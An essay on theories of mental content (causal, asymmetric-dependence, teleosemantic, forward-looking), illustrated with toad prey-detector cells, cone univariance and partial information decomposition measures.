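A frog will starve among insects that don't move, yet it leaps at almost anything insect-sized that moves like an insect, including a scrap of meat on a string. Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959), in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, looked for the cause in the optic nerve. They used magnets to move small objects over the inside of a metal dome in front of a motionless frog's eye, and recorded the activity of single nerve fibres. They looked for the stimulus that made a fibre most active, then worked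 out which of its features mattered by checking that changes in the others made little difference.

Lettvin and colleagues found four main kinds of fibre, each covering a small patch of the frog's view. One kind responded best to a small dark object with a sharp, curved edge that moved into its patch. A dark square wider than the patch had no effect if it entered side first, but produced a good response if a corner came first. These fibres did not respond when the team waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers in front of the frog. They responded strongly when the team slid a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when the team fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together. Lettvin and colleagues wrote that they were tempted to call the fibres "bug perceivers".

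The frogs lay still throughout, so the recordings couldn't show whether these fibres make a frog snap. The physiologist Otto-Joachim Grüsser later showed that no type of fibre from a frog's or toad's eye responds specifically to prey, so the brain must help distinguish prey from other things.

From the 1960s on, Jörg-Peter Ewert and his coworkers put a toad in a glass cylinder, moved pieces of cardboard around it, and counted how often it turned towards them, which is the first step in catching prey. In one series they started with a square 2.5 millimetres wide. Toads turned towards it more often, up to a limit, when it was lengthened in its direction of motion, like a worm, and less often when it was lengthened across that direction. The same strip of cardboard could therefore attract a toad when it moved lengthwise but not when it moved sideways.

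Cells in the optic tectum, a visual area of the midbrain, follow the same pattern. Ewert's group recorded from one class of them, the T5.2 cells, in freely moving toads. When a strip 20 millimetres long crossed a toad's view lengthwise, a T5.2 cell fired a strong burst just before the toad turned. When the strip moved broadside, the cell hardly fired and the toad didn't turn. Collier (2018), in *Seeing Past Causes*, describes the wiring behind this. Cells that respond to length along the path of motion excite the T5.2 cells, and cells that respond to length across it inhibit them. After Ewert's group destroyed the area that supplies the inhibition, a T5.2 cell fired strongly at the broadside strip and the toad turned to hunt it.

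Because the experimenters set the strip's shape and direction, these results show that T5.2 firing carries causal information about both. However, the cells respond very weakly to anything when the toad has just eaten, and Ewert thinks several classes of cell select a response together, so T5.2 cells are not purely prey detectors. Philosophers usually set these complications aside and ask what a burst of T5.2 firing represents.

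### Four candidates

The burst might represent a small moving thing, worm-like motion (something longer along its path than across it), prey, or food. When a mealworm crawls past, all four are present. Other cases separate them:

| What sets off the cells | Small moving thing | Worm-like motion | Prey | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A strip of meat that someone pulls along lengthwise | correct | correct | error | correct |
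| A cardboard strip moving lengthwise | correct | correct | error | error |
| A cardboard strip moving broadside, after the brain damage | correct | error | error | error |
| An experimenter's electrode, with nothing in view | error | error | error | error |

Such cases also arise outside the laboratory. Collier notes that T5.2 cells fire in response to the red earthworm *Eisenia foetida*, which toads try to catch even though they find it distasteful. If the cells represent worm-like motion, they represent this earthworm correctly. If they represent prey, they misrepresent it, at least if a distasteful worm doesn't count as prey. People can agree about everything that makes the cells fire and still disagree about which column of the table is right.

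### A cow on a dark night

In Jerry Fodor's best-known example of the disjunction problem, someone sees a cow in a field on a dark night and thinks "horse". We want to call this thought mistaken. But if a thought represents whatever causes it, this one represents "horse or cow on a dark night" and is therefore true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* points out that on such a theory every would-be error becomes a correct representation as soon as it happens. By the same reasoning, T5.2 firing would represent "worm, cardboard strip or electrode", and every entry in the table would read "correct".

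It is tempting to think that a cell's errors are the occasions when it is uninformative, so that a more informative cell would have a clearer content. A small calculation shows why this doesn't work. Suppose that a toad's T5.2 cells fire at every worm and at every twig that drifts past lengthwise, and at nothing else. Of the moving objects that the toad meets, 50% are worms, 10% are such twigs, and 40% are other things. Let $W$ be whether an object is a worm and $F$ whether the cells fire. Then

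$$I(W;F) = H(F) - H(F \mid W) = 0.97 - 0.36 = 0.61 \text{ bits}$$

If the worms and the twigs swap frequencies, the figure falls to 0.08 bits. If the toad's eyesight sharpens so that only the straighter half of the twigs set off the cells, the figure rises to 0.76 bits. Neither change gives us a reason to start or stop calling a snap at a straight twig a mistake. Both changes affect how often the toad snaps at twigs, but whether those snaps are errors depends on what the cells represent.

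A rule that picks the candidate about which the firing carries the most information again favours the longest list. In the original pond, the firing carries 0.97 bits about whether an object is "a worm or a lengthwise twig". That is the whole entropy of the firing, so no candidate could do better. Anyone who thinks the twig fools the toad needs some other reason to prefer "worm".

### Which causes count

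In early work, Dretske proposed that only the causes at work during a learning period determine content. Fodor objected with a case in which someone learns to think "horse" by looking only at horses in daylight. If a cow had wandered past on a dark night during the lessons, it would have produced the same thought. The learner's state was already sensitive to horses or dark cows, even though the lessons happened to include no cows. Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, adds that real learners make mistakes during training and may keep improving for decades, so there is rarely an error-free period to appeal to.

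The toad is an even harder case for this approach because it prefers worm-like motion as soon as it leaves the water and begins to hunt on land. It does not learn this preference, though experience can modify it later.

Fodor's own solution, published in the late 1980s, is that cows on dark nights cause the thought "horse" only because horses cause it and the cows look like horses. If horses stopped causing the thought, cows would stop too, but horses would still cause it if cows stopped, perhaps because the person bought a torch. On this account, called *asymmetric dependence*, a state represents horses if horses cause it and everything else that causes it does so only because horses do. The thought can then be false when a cow causes it, and nobody has to appeal to learning, identify a special period or say what the thought is for.

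Applying the test to a toad means imagining one connection broken at a time. If worm-like motion no longer set off the T5.2 cells, worms wouldn't either, because worms affect the cells only through how they look and move. If all worms rolled up into balls, they would no longer set off the cells, but cardboard strips still would. So the effect of prey depends on the effect of worm-like motion and not the other way round, which makes worm-like motion the content and the snap at cardboard correct. Fodor would probably have accepted this. In a passage Buckner quotes, he says that frogs have "no way at all of telling flies from bee-bees", small metal pellets that frogs will apparently snap at forever.

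However, the test that favors worm-like motion can also be applied to the pattern of light on the retina, through which worms and cardboard both affect the cells. If that pattern no longer had its effect, the object's motion would have none either, so by the same reasoning the cells represent the pattern of light. Fodor's point about open-ended lists doesn't avoid this conclusion, because the toad's detector is built in and responds to a limited range of patterns.

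Another question is why the dependence holds. With the word "horse", this is easy to explain, because speakers intend to use it for horses and apply it to cows only when they mistake them for horses. But an intention to talk about horses already has content, so a theory of content can't rely on it. Without such an explanation, Fodor has to treat the asymmetry as a basic fact about what would cause what. There are such facts about the toad, but they support nearer causes as what its detector represents.

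### What the detector is for

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. On the account of function that most teleosemantic theories use, its function is to pump, because natural selection favoured ancestral hearts for pumping, which helped their owners survive and reproduce. The noise was a by-product that made no such contribution. A diseased heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping. Teleosemantics tries to explain error in the same way, as the failure of a state, or of the system producing it, to do something it is supposed to do.

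Dretske adopted this idea in 1986, proposing that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. He illustrated a problem with it using ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets draw the bacteria towards magnetic north, which in their surroundings leads down into low-oxygen sediment, where they thrive. Someone who holds a bar magnet nearby can lead them up to their deaths. In that case the internal magnets have misrepresented if their function is to indicate such sediment, but have worked perfectly if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Selection favoured the magnets for doing both, since the bacteria found the sediment by following the field.

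The toad raises the same difficulty. Its ancestors' T5.2 cells fired at worm-like things, the firing helped those toads catch them, and the catch fed the toads. Each step helped this type of cell survive, so anyone who appeals to natural selection has to specify which step determines what the cells represent.

Millikan, whose theory Mann draws on, explains a signal's meaning through the system that uses it, which she calls its *consumer*. In a frog or toad, the visual system produces the signal, and the machinery for catching prey consumes it. On Millikan's theory, the signal means what it had to correspond to when the consumer's response helped ancestors survive. For example, when a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive. Diving helped their ancestors when there was danger nearby, so the splash means danger, even if many splashes are false alarms. The machinery for catching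 prey helped ancestral frogs when there was food in front of them. The signal therefore means "food here", and a snap at cardboard or a metal pellet is an error.

This account handles several problems that purely statistical theories could not. The signal doesn't represent the light on the retina, because light doesn't feed a frog. What it represents also doesn't depend on how often the frog succeeds. Food must have been present often enough for snapping to benefit frogs, but that may have been in only a minority of snaps.

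Millikan's account may include too much in what the signal means. Frogs also needed oxygen to benefit from a catch, but defenders of Millikan can exclude oxygen because it is present whether or not the signal occurs. Infection is harder to exclude. An infected fly could make a frog ill, so Karen Neander objected that on this account the signal ought to mean "uninfected food", with a further condition that no crow is nearby. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Millikan's reply that the visual system could have the function of signalling such a specific condition only if something reaching the eye carried information about it, and nothing does. But what reaches the eye carries information about food only because small moving things are often edible, and they are often both edible and uninfected. Millikan needs to explain why only the correlation with food is good enough.

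Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu presents a different challenge. The kimu are imaginary colour-blind creatures. A mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause and that they enjoy, so they climb a hill each morning to see the sunrise. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley below at dawn, so the climbers escape them and leave more descendants, without knowing that snorf exist. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are no snorf here. Pietroski thinks it plainly means red, because the kimu would hurry over to a red flag planted among a crowd of snorf. Millikan accepts her theory's strange result, arguing that what a state represents can differ from what causes it. Otherwise, she says, a tortoise could not think "food this way", since it can't see that a plant is nutritious.

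Neander's theory, by contrast, starts from the causes of the signal. She asks what the visual system was selected to respond to, where responding to something means being changed by it. Selection can favour a system only for sensitivities it has. A frog's eye and brain are sensitive to size, darkness and movement, but not to nutritional value. So for Neander, the frog's signal means "something small, dark and moving", the toad's means "something worm-like", and the kimu's means "red".

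A pattern of light on the retina also causes the signal, so Neander adds a rule to exclude it as the content. The visual system was selected for responding to certain patterns of light because that was how it responded to small, dark, moving things, and not the other way round. Under this rule, the signal represents the small, dark, moving thing rather than the light. Several critics doubt that the rule fits the rest of her theory, and Peter Schulte argues that it gives the wrong contents for certain imaginary cases and perhaps for smell.

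On Neander's theory, neither a pellet nor a cardboard strip fools the animal. The theory still allows for error, though some have thought it doesn't. Frogs with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs, which are not small, dark specks. Ewert's operation on toads had a similar effect, making a T5.2 cell fire in response to a strip moving broadside. On Neander's theory, these responses are misrepresentations caused by a malfunction in the animal rather than by misleading surroundings.

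Other philosophers want a compromise or see no need to choose. Nicholas Agar proposes that the frog's signal means "small, dark, moving frog food", which combines the features that caused the response with the one that made it useful. Bergman argues that the content is indeterminate, in the mild way that a vague word is, and that this explains why experts can't agree about it. Such indeterminacy is tolerable in a frog's signal but would be much less so in human beliefs, and Bergman argues that it doesn't spread to them.

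### Caused by prey, or found with it

The most direct dispute about causal information in this literature is between Neander and Collier. Neander holds that a signal represents what it has the function of being caused by. Collier proposes that it represents what it has the function of covarying with, whether or not that thing causes it. T5.2 firing covaries with worm-like motion and, less closely, with prey. Selection favoured both relationships, so Collier concludes that the firing has two contents, "worm-like" and "prey".

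The difference between the two proposals matches the difference between causal informativeness and mutual information. Replacing a real mealworm with a wax one that looks and moves exactly like it removes the food but changes nothing the toad's eyes can detect, so its T5.2 cells fire just as much. If we vary only whether the object is food, the causal informativeness of the firing about food is therefore zero. The mutual information between the firing and food is above zero, because many worm-like things in an ordinary pond are edible. So on the definition of causal informativeness used here, causal information can support "worm-like" as the content of the firing but not "food".

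Collier thinks this is a reason to look beyond causation. He agrees with Neander that "worm-like" best explains how the visual circuit works, since the circuit treats a distasteful earthworm like any other. But he also wants content to explain behaviour. If someone glances at a barometer and picks up an umbrella, we suppose he expects rain, because rain would make the umbrella appropriate. Similarly, shooting out its tongue is an appropriate response to prey, but a thing's shape alone gives a toad no reason to eat it. On this argument, "worm-like" content alone can't explain what toads are doing when they hunt.

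The two views differ when a cue stops being a good sign of what it used to accompany. Ganson, in *A role for representations in inflexible behavior*, discusses predators that have evolved to avoid the bright warning colours of poisonous prey. The colours, not the poison, cause the predator's visual state. Some harmless animals have the same colours, and Ganson points out that if they become a larger share of the animals with those colours, more of the predator's avoidance is wasted, even though colour still causes retreat in the same way. So the correlation between colour and poison helps explain why the behaviour succeeds, beyond what the behaviour's causes explain.

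Suppose that fishing lures replace most of the worms in a toad's pond. For Neander, the toad's cells correctly represent the lures as worm-like, and the toad goes hungry because worm-like things are no longer food. For Collier, each time the toad snaps at a lure, its state represents the lure as worm-like, which is right, and as prey, which is wrong. This differs from the disjunction problem because a state with the single content "worm-like or prey" would be right about the lure.

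Ganson's point shows that the correlation is explanatory, but it doesn't settle the case for Collier's. A biologist can explain why toads used to thrive by saying that their cells represented worm-like things and that worm-like things used to be edible. This explanation involves food but doesn't require food to be part of what the cells represent. Collier also needs the premise that a toad's behaviour is appropriate from the toad's own point of view, as picking up the umbrella is for the man with the barometer. That is plausible for people, who have reasons for what they do, but much less obvious for toads.

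A covariation theory also needs its own way to exclude the light on the retina, because the cells covary better with that light than with anything further away. A defender could borrow Neander's rule and say that selection favoured covarying with the light as a means of covarying with worm-like things. But selection also favoured covarying with worm-like things as a means of covarying with prey. The rule would then seem to exclude "worm-like" as well, leaving only "prey", and Collier would lose the content that he and Neander both want for explaining vision.

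The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Ganson's objection to Neander's requirement, which is that animals judge distance partly from visual cues that correlate with distance but are not caused by it. If a state can represent only its causes, it is hard to see how a state that depends on such cues could represent distance, yet vision scientists usually assume that it does.

### A toad with no ancestors

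All these theories derive functions from history, so they face an objection based on a thought experiment by Donald Davidson. Particles in a swamp collide by coincidence and form an exact physical copy of Davidson, called Swampman. Swampman talks like Davidson, but he has no ancestors and no past, so neither natural selection nor learning has given any part of him a function. According to these theories, then, none of his brain states represents anything. Likewise, a toad that formed in this way would catch worms as well as any other, but its T5.2 cells would represent neither prey nor worm-like motion.

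Many people find this hard to believe, especially in Swampman's case. If he has conscious experiences like Davidson's, it presumably *seems* to him that there is something red in front of him, and that already looks like a state with content. Fodor's theory avoids the result because it makes content depend on what would cause what now, not on the past.

Millikan and Neander reply that the intuition that Swampman has thoughts is mistaken. In 1700, water without H₂O seemed possible, but it never was, because water is H₂O. Similarly, if content depends on history, a Swampman with thoughts only seems possible. The comparison isn't evidence that content depends on history, so they need independent evidence for that, as there is for water being H₂O. David Papineau instead allows that Swampman might have thoughts, and says that teleosemantics only describes what content is in the actual world. Critics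 answer that a theory meant to reveal the nature of content can't treat exceptions like Swampman as irrelevant.

Nicholas Shea's account makes the result easier to accept. He holds that a behaviour can gain a function by helping the individual that performs it to survive, as well as through natural selection or learning. Swampman therefore has no content in his first moment but soon gains some. Once catching worms has helped the swamp toad stay alive, its behaviour has the function of catching worms, and its cells can succeed or fail in contributing to that outcome. Before then, Shea thinks, there is no such outcome for content to help explain.

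This shortens the period without content from a lifetime to perhaps a few hours, but it doesn't remove the oddity. The swamp toad's first snap and its hundredth might involve exactly the same firing in the same circuit, yet only the hundredth would involve a representation. Shea can reply that whether something counts as a success always depends on more than a momentary physical state. Those who reject this reply can turn to functions that don't depend on history. Bence Nanay holds that a trait has the function of doing something if doing it would contribute to the organism's fitness, which gives the swamp toad's cells a function from the start. Critics have attacked that account heavily.

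### Correcting mistakes

On Buckner's theory, what a state represents depends on future learning. It represents whatever learning from error would tend to make it indicate better, given the animal's surroundings. His example is his three-year-old daughter, who saw her first tiger at the zoo and called it a big kitty. She had never been able to distinguish cats from tigers, so neither her past nor her present abilities show that she meant cats. But she would learn the difference, as children do, and her concept would then apply to cats and exclude tigers. Buckner concludes that her concept already meant "cat" at the zoo, so she was mistaken to call the tiger a kitty.

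The learning uses only present information, so the future does not affect the present. An animal that takes a decoy for a duck expects it to quack. When it doesn't, the animal changes how much weight it gives to quacking and to looks. Buckner illustrates this with a model of the hippocampus, a brain structure involved in memory, as a network that predicts its own next inputs. The network adjusts its connections when its predictions fail and, because its capacity is limited, merges patterns that lead to the same outcomes. Over many rounds it tends to settle on clusters of features that go together in the world, and these clusters often correspond to natural kinds such as ducks. A state's content is the cluster it is heading towards, so the animal can have the content well before it finishes learning.

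The theory has the advantage of being testable. Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner studied ravens, which guard their hidden food when a rival can see them. Earlier experiments couldn't determine whether ravens represent *seeing* or merely the direction of another bird's gaze, because the rival's gaze was always visible. So the team taught ravens to watch through a peephole as an experimenter hid food, and then to steal it. Later the ravens hid their own food beside an open peephole while a loudspeaker behind it played raven sounds. They couldn't see another bird's eyes, but they behaved as if a rival were watching. Buckner argues that the ravens had connected a new cue to the old ones, as we would expect if their state represented seeing all along.

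He thinks frogs have no forward-looking content, because he assumes that they keep snapping at pellets and never adjust. They may have a simpler sort of content that natural selection provides. The assumption is doubtful for toads. Wang and Ewert, in *Configurational pattern discrimination in toads*, describe toads that stop turning towards a worm-like dummy after seeing it many times. The toads may then respond again to a different dummy, so they haven't simply grown tired. Wang and Ewert suggest that this could keep toads from repeatedly approaching leaves in the wind or objects floating on water.

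But the toad loses interest because the pattern keeps coming back, not because it has discovered that the pattern is inedible. It might do the same with a real worm behind glass. Evidence of learning from food is closer to what Buckner needs. When experimenters repeatedly offer toads mealworms by hand, the toads begin to treat the hand as prey. This suggests that eating can change what triggers hunting, and so that the toad's state might be coming to indicate food better. However, the trained toads also come to respond to large moving objects in general, which outside a laboratory are more often predators than meals. Buckner's definition depends on where learning would systematically lead in the toad's own surroundings, which a few weeks of hand-feeding can't show.

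The definition also requires the learning to be "properly functioning". Without that requirement, if a brain injury made an animal's mistakes worse with practice, the content would be whatever the injured brain drifted towards. So Buckner still needs an account of function. If he takes it from natural selection, a swamp toad would have no forward-looking content either, even if it learned from its mistakes as well as any ordinary toad.

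## A single cone cell: wavelength and intensity in one signal

A toad's T5.2 cells fire only after several earlier stages have processed what the eye receives. *Cones*, the cells that provide daylight and colour vision, are at the first stage. They are much simpler than a prey detector, and what makes them respond is well understood. A cone responds when its pigment absorbs photons, the particles that make up light. But the number of photons it absorbs depends on both the wavelength and the intensity of the light. A cone is therefore a *multi-source sensor*, one whose single output depends on two or more sources that vary separately.

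### Univariance

In a lecture in April 1970, the physiologist William Rushton called the resulting limitation the *principle of univariance*. As reprinted in Today in Science History's *Univariance Quotes*, the principle is that a receptor's output "depends upon its quantum catch, but not upon what quanta are caught". The quanta are photons, and the quantum catch is the number the receptor absorbs.

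A photon's wavelength affects the chance that a cone will absorb it but has no effect after absorption. *Color vision in insects* explains that the information about wavelength is lost at that moment.

If a cone absorbs every green photon that reaches it and half of the orange ones, it will absorb 100 photons when 100 green ones arrive and about 100 when 200 orange ones arrive, so its output will be the same. Real cones behave this way. *Reconciling Color Vision Models With Midget Ganglion Cell Receptive Fields* gives the example of the human M cone, which is most sensitive to medium wavelengths. This cone is equally likely to absorb a photon of 467 nanometres, which looks blue, and one of 582 nanometres, which looks yellow. It is twice as likely to absorb a photon of 535 nanometres, but 467-nanometre light of twice the intensity produces the same output.

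A second cone, B, absorbs 40% of green photons and 80% of orange ones. It therefore absorbs 40 of the 100 green photons and 160 of the 200 orange ones, whereas cone A absorbed the same number from each light. The ratio of B's catch to A's is more useful still, because it stays at 0.4 for green light and 1.6 for orange light however bright the light is. Rushton held that colour sensation depends on the ratios between the outputs of three classes of cone.

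A second type of cone helps separate wavelength from intensity only if the nervous system compares the outputs of the two types. Skorupski and Chittka (2009, *Is colour cognitive?*) point out that it could instead pool them, which would make it more sensitive to dim light. Adding the catches of A and B gives 1.4 for every green photon and 1.3 for every orange one. The total is then 182 for either 130 green photons or 140 orange ones, so the pooled signal, like that of a single cone, can't distinguish a change in wavelength from a change in intensity.

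Behaviour can reveal whether an animal makes the comparison. Karl von Frisch trained honeybees to feed on a coloured card, then placed the card among others in many shades of grey. If the bees had relied on intensity alone, they should have confused the coloured card with at least one of the greys, but they picked it out. Male glow-worms prefer the brighter of two green lights, yet they choose the dimmer one if an experimenter adds blue to the brighter. A pooled signal could not explain this, because adding blue light can only increase the total photon catch.

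### Metamers

Two cone types can distinguish green from orange, but a third wavelength can confuse them. Suppose that cone A absorbs 75% of yellow photons and cone B absorbs 60%. If 100 yellow photons reach each cone, A absorbs 75 and B absorbs 60. A mixture of 50 green and 50 orange photons gives

$$50 + 0.5 \times 50 = 75 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.4 \times 50 + 0.8 \times 50 = 60$$

The mixture and the pure yellow light therefore have the same effect on both cones. Lights with different spectra that match in this way are called *metamers*. Colour screens depend on them, since a screen produces yellow by mixing red and green light.

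Humans have a third type of cone, but it responds mainly to short wavelengths and hardly at all to green, yellow or orange, so it does little to separate these lights. Moving its sensitivity would break this match but allow others. The reason is clear from the formula for a quantum catch, which *A generalized equation for the calculation of receptor noise limited colour distances* gives with an extra factor for the background light:

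$$q_i = \int a_i(\lambda)\,E(\lambda)\,d\lambda$$

Here $E(\lambda)$ is the amount of light at wavelength $\lambda$, and $a_i(\lambda)$ is the sensitivity of cone type $i$ at that wavelength. The integral adds up the light across the spectrum, weighted by the cone's sensitivity. Three types of cone reduce the spectrum to three such totals, although the light can vary independently at far more than three wavelengths. If a light has some energy at every wavelength, one can add a little at some wavelengths and remove a little at others so that all three totals stay the same. Every such light therefore has infinitely many metamers. A fourth type of cone would rule out only some of them.

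If we already know that a light contains only green and orange, the catches of A and B determine how much of each it contains. Gas sensor arrays, which also respond to many sources, rely on similar restrictions.

### One output, two causes

Univariance also complicates the measurement of causal informativeness. Suppose that one fair coin determines whether a light is green or orange, and another determines whether 100 or 200 photons reach cone A. Ignoring chance variation in how many photons it absorbs, the cone's catch is:

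| | 100 photons | 200 photons |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 100 | 200 |
| Orange | 50 | 100 |

This has the same structure as adding two fair bits. If we give the light one point for being green and one for being bright, catches of 50, 100 and 200 correspond to totals of 0, 1 and 2.

The three possible outputs have probabilities of ¼, ½ and ¼, so the output's entropy is 1.5 bits. Wavelength and intensity together determine the output, so it carries all 1.5 bits about the pair. It carries less about wavelength alone. If an experimenter sets the light to green but leaves the intensity to the coin, the output is 100 or 200, each with probability ½. Averaged over both wavelengths, 100 has probability ½ and 200 has probability ¼. The formula for causal informativeness divides each output's probability under green light by its average probability, which gives 1 for 100 and 2 for 200. The base-2 logarithms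 of these ratios are 0 and 1, which average to 0.5 bits. Setting the light to orange gives the same result. The output also carries 0.5 bits about intensity.

These two amounts add up to only 1 bit, half a bit less than the output carries about the pair, because the output carries more information about wavelength when we know the intensity, and vice versa. If we know that 100 photons arrived, an output of 100 means green and an output of 50 means orange, so the output carries a full bit about wavelength. Adding the 0.5 bits about intensity gives 1.5 bits.

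A sensor that reports only whether two bits differ is a more extreme case. Suppose a staircase lamp has one switch at the top and another at the bottom, and is on when the switches are in different positions. Each switch is equally likely to be up or down. Flicking either switch always changes the lamp, so each switch is a source. But if someone sets the top switch and leaves the bottom one to chance, the lamp is on half the time, whether the top switch is set to "up" or "down". The same is true with the switches reversed. The lamp's causal informativeness is therefore 0 bits about either switch alone and 1 bit about the pair.

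So a variable can be a cause of a reading that has no causal informativeness about that variable. Moving a switch always changes whether the lamp is on, but it leaves the overall probability that the lamp is on unchanged, and the formula uses only probabilities. The result also depends on how people use the other switch. If the bottom switch is up nine times out of ten, the lamp carries 0.53 bits about the top one, with the same wiring.

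### Synergy and its rival measures

*Synergy* is the information that two variables provide only in combination, which *Multivariate information measures* (2011) describes as the bonus from knowing them together instead of separately. Measuring it precisely has proved difficult. Williams and Beer's *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (2010) proposed *partial information decomposition*, which divides information into redundant, unique and synergistic parts.

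Let $W$ be the wavelength, $N$ the number of photons and $Y$ the cone's output. Redundant information about the output is available from either $W$ or $N$. Unique information is available from only one of them, and synergistic information only from both together. The parts must satisfy

$$I(W;Y) = \text{red} + \text{unq}_W$$
$$I(N;Y) = \text{red} + \text{unq}_N$$
$$I(W,N;Y) = \text{red} + \text{unq}_W + \text{unq}_N + \text{syn}$$

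Independent coin tosses set $W$ and $N$, so mutual information and causal informativeness are equal here.

For the lamp, the totals on the left are 0, 0 and 1. If none of the parts can be negative, the redundant and unique parts must all be zero, so the whole bit is synergy. For the cone, the totals are 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, which gives three equations with four unknowns. Subtracting the first two from the third shows that synergy exceeds redundancy by 0.5 bits, but Shannon's theory doesn't determine either amount. To calculate them, someone has to define one of the parts independently.

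Williams and Beer define redundancy by calculating how much information each variable provides about each possible output, taking the smaller amount, and averaging over the outputs. Wavelength and intensity are equally informative about each of the cone's outputs, so the redundancy is the full 0.5 bits. Ince (2016), in *Measuring multivariate redundant information with pointwise common change in surprisal*, treats only the change in surprisal common to the variables as redundant. James, Emenheiser and Crutchfield offer a third definition, based on the dependencies between the variables.

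Kolchinsky applied eight measures to the sum of two fair bits in *A Novel Approach to the Partial Information Decomposition* (2019). Four gave a redundancy of 0.5 bits, three gave 0, and one gave 0.189. The equations then determine the other parts:

| Definition | Redundant | Unique to wavelength | Unique to intensity | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and Beer | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| James and colleagues | 0.189 | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.689 |
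| Ince | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both extremes have some merit. Knowing the wavelength and knowing the intensity are equally useful for predicting the cone's output, so it is reasonable to say that neither provides unique information. But the two are independent, so knowing one doesn't help predict the other, and it seems odd to say they provide the same information.

*A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (Harder and colleagues, 2012) argues that Williams and Beer's measure of redundancy compares amounts of information and ignores whether it is the same information. For a better sensor that reports both the wavelength and the intensity exactly, the measure gives a value of one bit of redundant information between the two sources, even though each source determines a different half of the report.

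Defenders can reply that the report is just one of four possible outputs, which we could label A, B, C and D. The statistics don't show that each output has two halves. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, explain that if relabelling the outputs should make no difference, intuitions about which source caused which half can't guide the choice of measure. Chicharro would rather give up the relabelling rule, because he thinks the labels' meanings matter. If he is right, we need an account of what a sensor's outputs mean before we can decompose the information in them, so the decomposition can't give them their meaning.

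The difficulties increase with three sources. For example, two sources could be independent fair bits, a third could record whether they differ, and the output could report all three. Each source provides one bit about the output. Any two are independent, so by the critics' standard no two share any information. That makes three separate bits, but the output contains only two, because any two sources determine the third. The standard therefore conflicts with other widely accepted requirements, including that relabelling should make no difference and that no part should be negative. *The Whole Is Less than the Sum of Parts* (2025) attributes the conflict to the assumption that the parts must add up to the total, which Kolchinsky also partly rejects.

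Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches and find no consensus. *Redundancy and synergy in multivariate Gaussians via the Blackwell order* (October 2026) still compares rival measures. The grounding claim therefore can't safely rely on "unique information" to pick out one source as the content. The cone carries 0, 0.311 or 0.5 bits of unique information about wavelength, depending on the measure, and we can't determine from physiology which figure to use.

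### What does one cone represent?

One answer is that a cone's output represents its photon catch. Hatfield (1992), in *Color Perception and Neural Encoding*, quotes the physiologist Horace Barlow, who called the senses that respond to the outside world "specialised interoceptors" because they sense it only through its physical and chemical effects on their own cells. The distance problem arises here too, since the photon catch is the best candidate in terms of bits, for the same reason that the voltage is for the fuel gauge.

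The answer allows the cell's output to be wrong, because random activity in the cell could make it too high for the number of photons absorbed. It also helps explain how later cells calculate ratios. But it doesn't explain why a bee finds the blue card. A bee benefits from finding flowers, and absorbing photons matters only because it helps the bee find them.

Another answer is that the output represents a disjunction of lights. An output of 100 from cone A would mean "100 green photons, or 200 orange ones, or 50 green and 100 orange ones, and so on". In a healthy eye, this is true whenever the cone's catch is 100, so the two answers agree. They differ when the lens yellows with age and absorbs some of the short-wavelength light before it reaches the cone. The output still matches the catch, but it no longer matches the light entering the eye.

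That counts as an error only if the list is limited to lights that would produce the output in a healthy eye. Without that limit, the disjunction problem returns. Like Stampe's normal conditions, the limit depends on what the eye is supposed to do.

Perhaps the output instead represents both wavelength and intensity, just as Collier said that a toad's T5.2 firing has the two contents "worm-like" and "prey". A cone's output carries 0.5 bits about each, but its content would have to specify something about both. An output of 200 from cone A could mean "green" and "bright", while an output of 100 leaves both wavelengths and both intensities equally likely. More realistic cones have the same problem. In Oxford University Press' *The Principle of Univariance*, a simulation for students, only a bright light of about 550 nanometres can make the cone fire at its maximum rate, but many different lights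 can produce a medium rate.

An output of 100 does rule out light that is both green and bright, or both orange and dim. A list of separate contents for wavelength and intensity leaves this out, because the output carries information about how the two are related. The problem is worse for the staircase lamp. If we consider each switch separately, the lamp represents nothing, but someone who knows the wiring can tell from the lamp that the switches are in different positions.

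If we allow contents about combinations, such as "either green and dim or orange and bright", this answer becomes the same as the disjunction of lights.

The last answer is that a cone's output represents nothing determinate until something compares it with other outputs. A cone might contribute to perception as a letter contributes to the meaning of many words, without having a meaning of its own. Comparing the outputs of different types of cone helps to reveal wavelength, while comparing those of neighbouring cones, whatever their type, reveals differences between places in the image. Pooling outputs gives a better measure of brightness. The same output can be used in all three ways, so we can't conclude from the cone alone that it is for detecting wavelength or for detecting edges.

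This fits how cones help an animal, but it makes their content depend on what later cells do. It can also be hard to find where the comparison takes place. Skorupski and Chittka note that different receptors might drive different movements, and that these movements might inhibit each other. Adding blue light could then deter a male glow-worm even if no part of its visual system compared blue with green. It is unclear whether a conflict between two movements would give the receptors' outputs any content about colour.

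The fourth answer raises a further problem for anyone who defines computation as an operation on representations. If a cell computes the ratio of two cones' outputs, then by that definition the outputs must already represent something. The best candidate is the photon catch, so defenders of the fourth answer would have to accept the first one too. They can avoid this by rejecting the definition and saying that the comparison is a physical process whose result is the first thing with content. But then they must also reject Geiger and colleagues' assumption that a system's inputs already have content before its inner workings are explained.

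It seems reasonable to use both the photon catch and the comparison, because they explain different things. The photon catch better explains how the next cell works, since that cell responds the same way to any light that produces the same catch. But the catch reveals little about what the animal perceives, where the comparison matters more. A defender of the grounding claim could accept the catch's role because it carries the most information, but would need to appeal to how the signal is used to explain the comparison's role in perception.

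### Does a match lose information?

Two surfaces with different spectra can look the same, which is called a metameric match. Barlow thought the task of colour vision is to distinguish different distributions of energy over the spectrum, so he saw every such match as a loss of information and a failure. Hatfield disagrees, arguing that colour vision helps animals to distinguish the surfaces that matter to them in their own surroundings, and that a match need not make it any worse at that.

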